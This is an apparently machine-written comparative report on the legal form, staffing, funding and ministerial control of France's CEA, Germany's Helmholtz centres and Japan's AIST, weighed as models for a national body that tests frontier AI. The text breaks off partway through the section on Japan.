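# Public research establishments in France, Germany and Japan as models of state science capacity

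## What state science capacity means, and the three cases

A public research establishment is a permanent research body that gets most of its money from the state but sits outside the ministries. It has its own legal personality, which means it can sign contracts, own buildings and employ people. After 1945, governments set up many such bodies for work that needed large equipment and long programmes, such as nuclear energy and aerospace. Well-known examples are France's Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives (CEA), the centres of Germany's Helmholtz Association, and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

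Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. One proposal is to house this work in a permanent establishment modelled on CEA, a Helmholtz centre or AIST. Whether that is a good idea depends on who gives such establishments orders in practice, what they may pay, and how well they do what the state wants.

### People, equipment and a route to ministers

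State science capacity is the state's lasting ability to do and judge technical work with its own people and equipment. This excludes task forces that disband after delivering a report, as well as consultants and borrowed laboratories. The definition includes both doing and judging because they are hard to separate. A ministry that must decide whether a reactor design is sound needs someone who has worked on reactors, and people who stop practising probably lose that knowledge within a few years.

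Capacity in this sense requires people, equipment, and a way for those people's judgement to reach ministers. A state can have any one of these without the others.

Public research establishments employ many people who do not carry out research themselves. Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation du CEA* (2025), written by a committee that France's research evaluation agency convened, covers the civil research side of CEA, which had 10,210 permanent full-time equivalents in 2023. Of these, 6,586 were researchers, engineers and technicians in operational work, and 3,509 were in general support, some of whom also served the clean-up of old nuclear sites. There was therefore about one support post for every two technical ones, so a cost estimate for a new national body based only on its number of scientists would be well too low.

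Equipment takes years to build and needs staff who already know it. CEA takes part in 49 of the 108 large research facilities on the French state's 2021 roadmap. In the year to March 2026, AIST opened Japan's first shared pilot line for developing the most advanced logic chips on 300-millimetre wafers.

The route to ministers is the easiest of the three to overlook. French regulations require CEA to follow scientific, technical and economic developments abroad to inform the government, particularly when it negotiates international agreements. AIST has a technology intelligence division that works with the industry ministry and the patent office, and it reports that it helped the Japanese government choose priority "frontier" fields. A duty to advise is weaker evidence than a decision that the advice changed, but such decisions are hard to observe from outside.

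The response to the 2025 eruption of Shinmoedake, in southern Japan, is a small example of all three working together. AIST's geologists surveyed the volcano with drones and other instruments, assessed how the eruption might develop, and passed the results into the government's disaster response. AIST already employed the geologists, and the government already knew whom to ask. A ministry probably could not have hired such a team after the eruption had begun.

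### How an establishment differs from other bodies

A ministry unit has no legal personality. The minister can give it orders directly and get an answer the same day. But its staff are usually on civil service terms, its funding is a line in the ministry's budget, and a reorganisation can dissolve it. Such units are often poorly equipped, but Germany's national metrology institute, which belongs to the federal economics ministry, has large laboratories.

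A university institute often has excellent people and good equipment, but no particular duty to answer the state's questions. Masu Kazuya was president of the Tokyo Institute of Technology before taking charge of AIST's quantum computing centre. In AIST's annual report (AIST, 2025), he says that university researchers can often follow their own interests and convictions, while people expect AIST's work to serve national strategy or industry more directly. He adds that AIST's researchers have not always taken the national strategy fully to heart. The difference is therefore one of degree, and an establishment's staff may still think like academics.

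A grant-making agency pays other people to do research. Its officials become skilled at judging proposals, but they run no experiments. Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) works largely this way, and it supplied 44% of AIST's income from commissioned research in the year to March 2026. The two roles can overlap. Since 2024 CEA, which does its own research, has also run two of the seven "programme agencies" through which the French state coordinates research in a field. Hcéres urged it to be open about who receives money from their programmes. CEA also depends partly on project funding, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

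A public research establishment employs its own scientists, whereas at a contractor-run laboratory, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in the United States, the state owns the site and equipment and a company or consortium employs the staff. Using a contractor frees pay from civil service rules, but it also means that the experts work for the contractor and that the government needs a second group of experts to judge what the contractor tells it.

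CEA also calls itself a "research and technology organisation", a European term for non-profit bodies whose work runs from basic research to new products, in collaboration with public or private partners. The European association's members also include Helmholtz, Germany's Fraunhofer Society and the Belgian chip research centre Imec. The term describes what a body does but not who owns it or who can give it orders, which are the points that matter for state capacity.

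### CEA, Helmholtz and AIST

The French state created CEA in 1945 to develop atomic energy, and CEA built the country's nuclear deterrent and much of the basis of its nuclear industry. It is now the second-largest national research organisation in France by staff, after the general science body CNRS. In 2023 it had 21,763 employees, 1,433 of them doctoral candidates, and a budget of €6.1 billion. CEA's *Rapport financier 2025* (2025) records spending of €6.40 billion in 2025, almost half of it on defence programmes. According to CEA's *Nos avancées 2024-2025*, the military directorate uses this money to design and manufacture the warheads of the French nuclear forces, lead work on the reactors that drive the navy's submarines and aircraft carrier, and help the authorities counter nuclear proliferation and terrorism. On the civil side, energy takes 39.2% of the resources CEA devotes to its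 strategy, digital technology 33.5%, basic research 19.7% and medicine 7.5%.

The Helmholtz Association is an umbrella for 18 legally separate centres, which together employ roughly 46,000 people. It took its present name in 1995, but several of the centres go back to the nuclear research programmes of the 1950s. The centres work in six research fields, from energy and health to aeronautics and space, and they build and run instruments too large for a university, such as particle accelerators and a polar research ship. The Helmholtz Association's *Budget* gives a total of about €6.19 billion for 2024, with the federal government and the states (Länder) sharing the public part nine to one. That averages about €340 million per centre, so a typical Helmholtz centre is far smaller than CEA.

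The Japanese government created AIST in April 2001 by merging 15 institutes of the industry ministry's former technology agency with a training school for weights and measures. Its oldest part, the Geological Survey of Japan, began in 1882. The law requires AIST to research industrial technology, carry out the geological survey, set measurement standards, spread its results and train specialists. It had 3,082 permanent staff at the end of March 2026, 59 more than a year before. AIST counted 12,322 people working there in March 2025, including 2,287 of its own researchers, 3,217 people on temporary contracts and 5,869 visitors from companies, universities and elsewhere.

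AIST's spending is a better guide to its size than its income. In the year to March 2026 it planned for ¥149.7 billion but received ¥271.4 billion, because a supplementary budget added ¥98.8 billion for advanced chips and AI during the year. It spent ¥146.0 billion, which is less than €1 billion at the exchange rates of recent years. Its opening budget for the following year is lower, at ¥127.4 billion.

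| | CEA | Helmholtz Association | AIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1945 | 1995 under its present name | 2001 |
| Make-up | Nine centres, five of them military | 18 legally separate centres | One institute with seven research departments |
| Staff | 21,763 employees (2023); 16,950 permanent full-time equivalents (2025) | Roughly 46,000 | 3,082 permanent staff (March 2026); 12,322 people in all, visitors included (March 2025) |
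| Money | €6.1 billion budget (2023); €6.40 billion spent (2025) | About €6.19 billion (2024) | ¥146.0 billion spent (year to March 2026) |
| Share from state grants | 64% of resources (2025) | About 70% (2024) | 66% of planned income (year to March 2026) |
| Main tasks | Nuclear deterrent, energy, digital technology, basic research | Large research programmes and instruments in six fields | Industrial technology, measurement standards, geology |
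| Figures from | Hcéres; CEA | Helmholtz Association, except founding date and staff | AIST; AIST; AIST |

The staff figures measure different things. CEA's figure of 21,763 includes every employee, while its figure of 16,950 excludes staff on temporary contracts and converts part-time work to full-time equivalents. AIST's figure of 3,082 excludes contract staff, who outnumber its permanent researchers.

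The grant shares are close, at around two thirds. CEA's 64% is an average across its defence and civil work. In 2025, state grants covered 97% of its defence resources and 37% of its civil ones. Much of the remaining civil funding is also public, and comes from the European Union, national investment programmes and a fund for dismantling old nuclear sites. The Helmholtz figure is rough. The association puts its public funding at about 70% and its third-party funding (competitive grants, contracts and money from companies) at about 36%. These add up to more than 100%, so some money is probably counted in both.

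In the year to March 2022, AIST's recurring grant, competitive funding and private funding stood at roughly seven to three to one. AIST wants the three to be equal by March 2032, within a total of about ¥200 billion. If it succeeds, the state will probably still provide most of its funding, but AIST will have to compete for half of that money.

### Why "public-law establishment" is a loose label

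The label "public-law establishment" fits the French and Japanese cases but not the German one. Public law governs the state and its organs. CEA is a French public industrial and commercial establishment (EPIC), and AIST is a Japanese incorporated administrative agency with its own statute.

The Helmholtz centres do not share a single legal form. Forschungszentrum Jülich, one of the largest, is a limited company owned by the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The German Aerospace Center is a registered association under private law. The German Cancer Research Center is a foundation under public law, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology is a public-law corporation that is also a university.

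A proposal to create a "public-law establishment" for AI leaves pay, secrecy and ministerial control undecided, because these depend on further rules that differ from one country to the next. CEA is a public-law body, yet it employs most of its staff under ordinary labour law. A state can also own and fund a permanent research body through an ordinary company, as at Jülich. The cases are all permanent bodies with legal personality, funded mainly by public money and kept at some distance from the ministry.

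### What a national body for frontier AI would have to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A standing national body for it would have at least these tasks:

- Test models before and after release. Before release, a developer has to give the testers access to something that the public has not seen. Testing has to go on afterwards because developers keep changing their models and users find new things to do with them.
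- Keep secrets, both the companies' and the state's. A company will want to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The state will want to protect what the tests reveal about weapons or about breaking into computer networks.
- Run large computing systems. Thorough testing means running a model a great many times, and some of the work is too sensitive for rented machines.
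- Advise ministers, often quickly, and also when the advice is unwelcome to a developer or to the ministry itself.
- Publish its methods, so that outsiders can repeat the tests and find the mistakes in them.

Most of this has some precedent at the three bodies. CEA both keeps weapons secrets and publishes basic physics. It also runs a computing centre south of Paris that is due to house Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale computer (one capable of a billion billion operations a second). AIST operates ABCI, a large computing system for AI that companies and universities can use. AIST's record on secrecy is less reassuring. After violations of Japan's unfair competition law in the 2023 financial year, it tightened its information security and in April 2025 set up a division for research security and integrity.

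Metrology, the science of measurement, may be the closest precedent for AI testing itself. AIST and its predecessors developed the standards against which Japanese industry checks its instruments, work that Masu calls "unglamorous but incredibly important". Like a measurement standard, a test of whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon is of little use unless other people accept it and can repeat it. AI tests differ from physical standards because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model on them. An AI body would therefore have to publish its testing methods while keeping some questions secret, and the same staff would have to do both.

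## France's CEA: a public establishment whose staff work under private law

A French public establishment is a public-law body that the state or a local authority creates for a limited purpose. If the purpose is administrative, the body follows the state's rules on budgets and accounts, and its permanent staff are mostly civil servants. If the purpose is industrial or commercial, the body is an EPIC (établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial), and private law covers most of its dealings with staff, suppliers and customers.

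CNRS and the computer science institute Inria are EPSTs (*établissements publics à caractère scientifique et technologique*), a research variant of the administrative public establishment. Under France's research code, the *Code de la recherche* (2026), an EPST's main purpose is neither industrial nor commercial, and its staff come under special civil-service statutes.

An EPIC's employees work under ordinary labour law, except for its head and, if it has one, its public accountant. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, states this rule in its guide *Établissements publics industriels et commerciaux*. An EPIC has no share capital, so no investor can buy a stake in it. Creditors cannot seize its property, and no court can declare it bankrupt. It may do only the work its founding texts assign to it, plus work that naturally complements that mission and directly helps the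 EPIC.

Protection from bankruptcy can raise state aid problems under EU law. In 2010 the European Commission decided that this protection gave the French post office an unlimited state guarantee, and that the cheaper credit resulting from the guarantee was state aid. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2014. A body can try to show that it gains no such advantage, but in 2020 the EU's General Court held that France had failed to show this for bank borrowing by IFP Énergies nouvelles, an energy research EPIC. The Conseil d'État advises the government to weigh this risk before creating any new EPIC.

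### Where CEA fits

When a public body's founding text does not name its category, French judges apply a test from a 1956 ruling. A body is industrial and commercial only if its activity resembles a private firm's, most of its money comes from that activity, and it runs differently from a government office. The CEA would probably fail this test, because most of its money comes from state grants and its work on nuclear warheads does not resemble a private firm's business.

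The research code and the decree that organises CEA, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées as *Décret n° 2016-311* (2016), both describe it as an establishment "of scientific, technical and industrial character", without the word "commercial". Yet the code's articles on CEA (L332-1 and following) come under the heading for EPICs. In *Les limites du recours aux gardes particuliers*, CEA's legal adviser, Marc Léger, describes CEA as a category of its own that the law treats as an EPIC, notably in its relations with staff.

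The Conseil d'État had rejected the idea of a separate category in 1978. The case concerned a 1975 government decree that let CEA move its nuclear materials business into a subsidiary, Cogema. The French Constitution leaves it to Parliament to set the rules for new categories of public establishment, and two unions argued that CEA was a category by itself, so only Parliament could change its mission in this way. The Conseil d'État found CEA comparable with other national establishments in its purpose, activities and supervision, and upheld the decree. "A category of its own" therefore reasonably describes CEA's label, but it is wrong as constitutional law, and the label gives CEA no special protection from government decrees.

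Most people simply call CEA an EPIC. Hcéres does, and so does CEA itself in its 2021 terms for contractors (*Cahier des clauses sociales particulières*), where the label appears next to its Paris trade register number.

### Money, contracts and patents

Many French public bodies have a public accountant, an official who checks and makes payments independently of the managers who order them. The space agency CNES has one, although it is an EPIC. CEA has none, according to its entry in the national business register, Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025). This should make its payments quicker, since no second official has to approve them. The research code also lets CEA keep its accounts by commercial rules and customs.

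The state has other controls over CEA's finances. CEA must keep its cash at the Treasury, which pays no interest on it, and get approval before taking out a public loan. The economy minister also appoints a control mission of four state inspectors, who report to the supervising ministers. One of the inspectors attends CEA's board meetings without a vote.

Under the 2016 decree, the board decides on contracts and purchases, and it can delegate part of this power to the administrator-general, who runs CEA. The board can also agree to settle disputes by arbitration, whereas EPICs normally need a decree to include arbitration in their contracts. CEA owns the inventions its employees make in their work, and the inventors may receive extra pay, under the same article of patent law that applies to private companies' employees.

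CEA may also set up subsidiaries and buy shares in companies. The 1978 ruling limited this power by striking out a clause that allowed Cogema to join other ventures without any guarantee of a public majority. The judges held that Parliament must set the rules for moving public enterprises into private hands. An EPST can also obtain permission to create subsidiaries and take shares, so this power only partly distinguishes CEA from an EPST.

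The restriction to a stated purpose matters most when CEA enters a new field. The research code defines its mission as nuclear energy for science, industry and defence, and CEA may extend some of this research to non-nuclear subjects on conditions the government sets. The decree adds support for industrial technology and research "in its fields of activity". CEA's work on chips and AI presumably rests on these clauses. If ministers wanted CEA to test frontier AI models for the state, writing that task into the decree would be safer than relying on such general wording.

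### A researcher at CEA and a researcher at Inria

Suppose that two computer scientists finish their doctorates, and that one joins Inria and the other joins CEA.

A researcher has to win a competition to get a post at Inria. The research minister decides how many posts to open and in which disciplines. A jury of scientists of at least the same rank as the post reads the applications, interviews the candidates and ranks them. A second jury, led by the head of the institute or a representative, decides the final list. The winner serves a probationary year and then becomes a tenured civil servant. These steps follow the decree on EPST staff as it stood in 2007, as consolidated by Amue, a French universities' agency (*Décret n° 83-1260*, 2007). Some details have changed since.

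CEA can simply offer a recruit a contract if it has a free post under its staff ceiling. Its board sets the general conditions of recruitment, employment and pay. In April 1970, CEA and its staff representatives signed a work agreement that supplemented the labour code. Later agreements cover particular subjects, including one on equality between women and men that CEA renewed in December 2020.

Dismissal rules also differ between CEA staff and tenured civil servants. French labour law requires a "real and serious cause" for dismissal, which can be economic, so CEA staff could in principle lose their jobs if their laboratory closed. A tenured civil servant whose post is abolished keeps civil-service status, and the state normally has to look for another post for them.

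The 1970 company agreement gives CEA's employees some protection against CEA as their employer, but it does not restrain a government that wants to reorganise CEA. It provides for a national committee to give its opinion on finding new posts for staff if CEA gives up part of its activities. In the Cogema case, the unions complained that nobody had consulted this committee. The Conseil d'État held that this did not affect the decree, because the committee dealt only with relations between CEA and its staff.

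Collective agreements also cause difficulty when the state moves whole teams. Under a bill to reform nuclear safety, about 180 employees were to move to CEA. The bill left their existing agreements to the ordinary rules of the labour code, but gave transitional protection to co-workers joining the new safety authority. During the debate, the Socialist deputies Leseul, Battistel and colleagues wanted the employees moving to CEA to have the same protection. A government that assembled an AI body from existing teams would probably face the same dispute.

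Moving from an EPST such as Inria to an EPIC such as the CEA is easier than moving the other way. Under the 2007 rules, a researcher who spent at least two years at another research body, a public authority or a company gained a year's seniority. Up to five years of research at an EPIC or a private organisation count towards a civil-service pension, and an EPIC may top up the salary of a researcher seconded to it. A CEA researcher can work at an EPST on a temporary contract of up to three years, renewable once, but normally has to enter a competition for a tenured post there.

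Researchers at an EPST have a personal right to publish their results, subject to the national interest and the rights of partners, whereas the decree on CEA gives the task of publishing to CEA as an institution. CEA's scientists still have some protection, because the research code requires the employment rules for public research staff to guarantee their scientific autonomy.

EPSTs and EPICs now differ less in how they hire. EPSTs may employ researchers on fixed-term or permanent contracts. Since a 2020 law, they can also hire someone for three to six years and then grant tenure as a research director. This route is normally limited to a fifth of recruitments in that grade. The same law lets both kinds of establishment offer contracts that last as long as a particular project. At an EPST, the employer has to show that the research has actually stopped, and cannot continue it by hiring new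 people for similar work. A state that only wants to employ AI specialists on contract does not need an EPIC.

### An official's move and a guard's strike

A French official who wants to move to a private business may need clearance from the ethics authority, HATVP, which checks for conflicts of interest. In 2022, HATVP had to decide whether CEA counted as a private business. Under the civil-service code, a public body counts as one if it works in a competitive sector under private-law rules, and CEA's employment contracts might suggest that it qualifies.

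The authority decided that it does not. According to HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-436 du 15 novembre 2022* (2022), CEA is funded mainly by public money, including grants it wins in competition. Its joint research with companies takes a technology as far as a prototype and does not exploit it commercially. The studies and services CEA sells are a small part of its activity and inseparable from the rest. HATVP therefore had no power to review the move.

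The ruling is hard to reconcile with the words "industrial and commercial", but it fits the 1956 test well, since HATVP looked at what CEA does and who funds it. It makes it easier for CEA to recruit from ministries, but also removes an outside check. As a partial safeguard, anyone in public research who gives expert advice to the French authorities must still first declare their links over the past five years with private organisations in the field concerned.

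HATVP did not have to consider the opposite move, from CEA to a company. That move is more worrying for a body that tests AI models, because its testers are likely to go on to work for the developers whose models they test. A government that copied CEA's legal form would have to write its own rule for such moves.

The guards at CEA's sites also have private-law contracts, although much of their work resembles that of the police or the fire service. They carry weapons, control access, fight fires and give first aid. Each site needs a licence for private security work, and each guard needs a professional card. According to Léger, CEA can, for safety reasons, order guards to stay at their posts during a strike.

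The law on strikes in public services starts from the Constitution, which recognises a right to strike within the laws that regulate it. In the Dehaene ruling of 1950, the Conseil d'État took this to mean that workers' interests have to be reconciled with the general interest (presented in Delvolvé and Genevois). In April 2013, it ruled on a case about maintenance at nuclear power stations (covered in Grévy 2013, *Droit administratif du travail*). It held that the managers of a private-law body that runs a public service may require strikers to work if the country's essential needs are at risk and the order is proportionate. Neither case was about CEA, but the reasoning probably extends to its guards. Such an order would be much harder to justify for a researcher whose absence endangers nobody.

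Because of their private status, CEA's guards can no longer take an oath and draw up official reports of offences on its land. A 2006 decree barred sworn private guards from carrying arms, and CEA chose to keep its guards armed.

### What the form leaves to ministers

CEA's legal form makes it the employer of its staff and the owner of its patents, but it does not determine how many people CEA can hire or what work they do. CEA's funding has to be included in the state budget every year. A committee under the prime minister sets its research programme, and the government appoints its administrator-general. The government can amend the 2016 decree without Parliament's approval. It did so in January 2018, on a small point about who stands in for an absent administrator-general.

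Setting up a similar body would also be mostly the government's decision. A decree is enough if the new establishment fits an existing category, although a 2013 circular from the prime minister requires a study of the need for it and its likely effects. A new establishment may not be necessary, because under a 2020 change to the research code the government can let CEA create an internal service with its own budget and administration, under a director whom ministers appoint.

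Pay shows how far CEA's powers as an employer depend on ministers. Formally, the board decides the general conditions of pay. In early 2025 the union CFDT asked CEA's management for a concession on pay, and the other unions joined in. After 18 months of reassurance from management, the answer came at a board meeting on 24 June 2026. According to CFDT's *Le NON de trop du CEA* (2026), the supervising ministries refused.

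## Germany's Helmholtz centres: legal forms and the 90:10 split of costs

Helmholtz consists of 19 legal persons, the 18 centres and the association that joins them, whereas CEA is a single legal person. A government that wants to use Helmholtz as a model therefore has to decide whether to copy a centre, the association, or the agreement under which the federal government and the states pay for the centres.

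Germany's large research centres formed a working group in 1970, long before they took the Helmholtz name. According to the Helmholtz Association's *Program orientation*, fifteen centres founded the present body on 12 September 2001. It is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.), the legal form that most German sports clubs use.

The association has little power over its members. Its statutes of September 2018 leave the planning, conduct and quality control of research to the centres (Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, 2018). The association coordinates their work, organises outside reviews and speaks for them in public. Its president has a say in the appointment of a centre's head but does not make the decision. A centre may leave at the end of any calendar year with 12 months' notice. Few are likely to leave, because the association's senate advises the governments on how much money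 each research programme should get, and a centre that left would presumably have to bargain for its funding alone.

### Four legal forms

| Legal form | Centres |
|---|---|
| Limited company (GmbH): 8 | Forschungszentrum Jülich; Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin; Helmholtz Munich; Hereon (materials and coasts); GSI (heavy ions); HZI (infection); UFZ (environment); CISPA (information security) |
| Registered association (e.V.): 3 | German Aerospace Center (DLR); Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf; DZNE (neurodegenerative diseases) |
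| Foundation under private law: 1 | DESY (particle accelerators) |
| Public-law body: 6 | Alfred Wegener Institute (polar research); German Cancer Research Center; GFZ (geosciences); GEOMAR (oceans); Max Delbrück Center (molecular medicine); Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) |

Twelve of the 18 centres are thus private-law bodies.

Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, which studies materials for energy and runs an electron storage ring, is a limited company. The federal government owns 90% of it and the state of Berlin 10%. It has a shareholders' meeting and a supervisory board, and prepares its accounts under the commercial code. Under German company law, the shareholders appoint the managing directors unless the articles of association give that power to the supervisory board. Besides the usual company audit, the centre's auditors had to check that it had spent its grants economically and for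 their intended purpose, according to RSM Ebner Stolz's *Prüfungsbericht Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*.

The federal government plans two further large research centres, one for astrophysics and one for chemistry, as limited companies in which it would hold 90%. The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) found that the draft articles of association required consensus for many decisions, which would give the small shareholders a veto even though the federal government would hold most of the shares. In its *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025), the office asked for federal influence to match the federal share of the funding.

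DLR is a registered association, so it has members and no owners. An association's members choose the board unless its statutes set a different procedure. The legal form does not determine which ministry is in charge. In May 2025 the chancellor moved responsibility for DLR by decree from the economics ministry to the research ministry, without changing its legal form.

DESY is a foundation, so it has no owners or members. Its charter sets out its purpose and who appoints its directors. For a public-law body, a state law usually sets these rules, so the state parliament can change them.

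A centre's legal form does not reliably show whether collective agreements bind it. Keller (2026), in *Stellungnahme*, written evidence to a Bundestag committee, lists the few centres that must follow one. DESY and Hereon belong to an employers' association, KIT is also bound, and the state law that set up GEOMAR ties it to public-sector agreements. These four are a private foundation, a limited company and two public-law bodies. Most other centres apply the federal and municipal agreement (TVöD) voluntarily by referring to it in each employment contract, and their staff have no right to demand this. Keller wrote for the education union GEW, which wants the agreements to be binding everywhere. Whatever its form, a centre that accepts federal grants also accepts the ban on better treatment, which limits what it can pay.

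### Karlsruhe: one body with two paymasters

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) is harder to classify than the other centres because it was formed in 2009 by merging the University of Karlsruhe, which belonged to the state of Baden-Württemberg, with a national research centre that was a limited company. It took over the tasks of both.

The 90:10 split covers only KIT's national research, while the state pays the university's basic costs. KIT therefore has to account for the two funds separately, even where the same professor teaches students and runs a large experiment. Until a constitutional amendment in 2014, the federal government could support projects at universities but could not fund a university permanently, so mixing the funds at KIT would also have been a constitutional problem.

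Unlike an ordinary centre, KIT trains students and awards degrees on the same campus as its large equipment. This would appeal to a body that had to recruit AI specialists. But KIT also has a second funder with its own aims, and its rules had to be set out in a special state law.

### Why the states have a vote

Under the German constitution, the states are responsible for universities and much of science policy. Article 91b allows the federal government and the states to agree to fund research together when the research matters beyond one state. Agreements that mainly concern universities need the consent of all 16 states, but agreements on bodies such as the Helmholtz centres do not.

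The governments settle such matters in the Joint Science Conference (GWK), which they set up under a 2007 agreement. *Änderung des GWK-Abkommens* (2026), a cabinet paper from Bremen's Senatorin für Umwelt, Klima und Wissenschaft, sets out its voting rules. The federal government casts 16 votes as a block, each state casts one, and a decision needs 29 of the 32. The federal government therefore needs the support of 13 states, and the states cannot decide anything without it. Joint funding also needs the vote of the state where the institution is located. If a decision is not unanimous, any government can take it to the chancellor and the state premiers within four weeks.

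The large centres upset the older balance between the federal government and the states. A commemorative history published by the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft describes them as the federal government's most important means of increasing its influence over research policy and reducing that of the states. The split of costs helps explain how the centres made this shift possible.

### The split on a centre with €100 million

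Basic funding is the recurring grant that supports a centre as a whole. For a grant of €100 million, the federal government pays €90 million and the host state pays €10 million. The federal government and the states split the basic funding of institutes in the Leibniz Association, another group of publicly funded bodies, equally, so an institute with the same grant would cost the states €50 million. GEOMAR moved from Leibniz to Helmholtz in 2012, which shifted most of the states' half of its basic funding to the federal government.

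If a state cut its contribution by €1 million and the federal government kept strictly to the 90:10 split, the federal contribution would fall by €9 million and the centre would lose €10 million in total.

Helmholtz receives the most joint funding from the federal government and the Länder. The Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Gemeinsame institutionelle Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025 (Soll)* puts Helmholtz's planned basic funding for 2025 at €4.23 billion, more than that of the Max Planck Society (€2.28 billion) and Fraunhofer (€1.03 billion) combined.

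### Who pays for growth

Since 2005 the federal government and the states have promised the large research organisations regular funding increases under the Pact for Research and Innovation. In return the organisations accept targets, for instance on technology transfer and on women in senior posts, and report on them every year. The fourth pact runs from 2021 to 2030 and is the first to last ten years. Bund und Länder's *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation IV in den Jahren 2021-2030* (2024) sets out the governments' aim to raise each organisation's grant by 3% a year, subject to annual budget talks and to the federal and state parliaments voting the money.

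From 2016 to 2020, the federal government paid for all funding growth. Since 2021, it and the states have shared new growth in the agreed ratio, which for Helmholtz is 90:10. The federal government kept paying the extra amount it had already taken on, without increasing it, and since 2024 the states have been taking over that amount in seven equal yearly steps. A footnote on the Helmholtz Association's budget page gives the mistaken impression that the federal government has paid for all growth since 2016.

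The effect is easiest to see on the centre with €100 million. Suppose that its grant stood at that level in 2015 and grew by exactly 3% every year:

| Year | Total grant | Federal government | Host state | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | €100.0m | €90.0m | €10.0m | 10.0% |
| 2020 | €115.9m | €105.9m | €10.0m | 8.6% |
| 2023 | €126.7m | €115.6m | €11.1m | 8.7% |
| 2030 | €155.8m | €140.2m | €15.6m | 10.0% |

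In 2020 the federal government pays €1.6 million more than its 90%. Removing that excess means the state's bill rises by about 41% between 2023 and 2030, while the centre's grant rises by 23%. The real figures for 2020 show a smaller gap. The federal research ministry (BMFTR) table *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder (institutionelle Förderung)* lists €3,217 million from the federal government and €325 million from the states, a state share of 9.2%. Special payments outside the ratio probably account for some of the difference.

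So far the governments have kept to the 3% target, according to the Bundesrechnungshof. The target applies to the organisation as a whole, so a single centre's grant can fall short of it. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin's planned grant fell from €162.9 million in 2024 to €161.9 million in 2025, with funding for running costs up by about 1% and funding for investment down by 9%.

### Why the published shares exceed 100%

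The association's published funding shares for 2024, about 70% from governments and 36% from third-party funding, add up to 106%. Most of the excess seems to come from rounding up the 70%. Subtracting one year's growth of 3% from the €4.23 billion planned for 2025 gives basic funding of about €4.10 billion in 2024, or 66% of that year's €6.19 billion budget. Adding the 36% from third-party funding brings the total to 102%. Differences between planned and actual figures, or a little double counting, could account for the rest. It is safer to say that roughly two thirds of the budget comes from basic funding and one third from third-party funding than to use the published shares.

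The 70% must leave out some public money, because much third-party funding is also public. Keller counts €8.7 billion in basic funding and €3.4 billion in public third-party funding for Helmholtz, Max Planck, Fraunhofer and Leibniz in 2024, together almost 90% of their combined budget. A Helmholtz centre's third-party funder is therefore often a ministry or the European Union, and sometimes the same ministry that pays the basic grant.

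### Hard to end and slow to change

This arrangement protects the centres well against sudden changes in political mood. No single minister can end it, and a state that withdrew would lose nine federal euros for every euro it saved. Ending the GWK agreement requires two years' notice.

The agreement's weakness is that it leaves unclear whether notice from one state ends only that state's part or the whole agreement. In 2026 officials drafted changes, which the conference was to consider on 10 July. Under the draft, each state could leave individually on three years' notice, and the agreement would continue as long as ten states remained. A host state that voted against joint funding would no longer prevent the others from paying, and it would take four governments to refer a dispute to the chancellor and premiers. The GWK's *Aktualisierung von Verwaltungsvereinbarungen* (2026) would also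 let other governments temporarily cover the share of a state that stopped paying. It took almost 20 years to address these basic points, which suggests that a pact among 17 governments changes slowly.

An existing Helmholtz centre is easier to expand than Max Planck or Fraunhofer, because contributions above the agreed share need the consent of only the federal government and the states involved. Extra money for Max Planck or Fraunhofer has so far needed the consent of all 16 states.

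Long-term funding commitments to the centres also leave less money for project grants. The research ministry had to find €431 million of unspecified savings in its draft budget for 2026, and because it treats the pact money as untouchable, the savings fall mainly on these grants. The federal financial plan keeps the ministry's total budget at about €21 billion until 2029, so each increase in pact money will raise the pact's share of it. The centres bear some of the cuts themselves, because they compete for the same grants.

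A ten-year promise also does not give a centre free use of its money within the year. From 2019 to 2025, annual blocks froze a quarter of the Helmholtz centres' operating budgets because the centres had carried so much unspent money forward. RSM Ebner Stolz report that the federal government lifted the 2025 block only in late July, after the association had agreed to limit what its centres carry over. The grant notice for 2026 contains no block.

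Creating a new centre takes longer than any other change. The two planned centres are based on a law to help coal-mining regions, and the finance ministry had to approve founding both companies. The audit office then asked for proof that permanent funding was economical and in the federal interest. It also invoked the "omnibus principle", which requires the government to check whether it can stop funding an existing recipient before it starts funding a new one.

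In 2022 the federal government converted project grants for five AI competence centres into permanent funding, rather than founding new centres for AI research. The federal budget sets aside €50 million a year for this, and the host states bear half the cost. The centres are based in universities. The coordinating universities receive the money and pass it on to their partners as project grants, so part of the permanent funding is temporary by the time it reaches the researchers.

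## Japan's incorporated administrative agencies and AIST's designated status

Germany's centres take four legal forms, but Japan has one general law for nearly all its state research bodies apart from the universities. Parliament passed the law in July 1999, creating the incorporated administrative agency, a public body with its own legal personality and multi-year goals set by a minister. A separate short act for each agency gives its name, purpose and permitted tasks.

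The first agencies began work in 2001, when the government reorganised its ministries. It wanted to separate making policy from carrying it out. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guidelines on evaluating agencies, *独立行政法人の評価に関する指針* (2014), ministries would get better at planning, and the new bodies would work better if they had some freedom in how they did so. Under the *Act on General Rules for Incorporated Administrative Agencies* (Japanese Law Translation, 1999), an agency takes on work that the public needs and the state does not have to do directly, but that private firms might not do properly or that a single body should do alone.

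### Fifteen laboratories become one institute

The industry ministry had 15 laboratories to convert, eight in the science city of Tsukuba and seven in the regions. The largest had almost 600 staff and the smallest about 50. Sawa Akihiro (澤), the head of personnel for the laboratories, was responsible for the conversion. In *独立行政法人化に当たって*, a talk from June 2001, he is unusually frank about the reasons for it.

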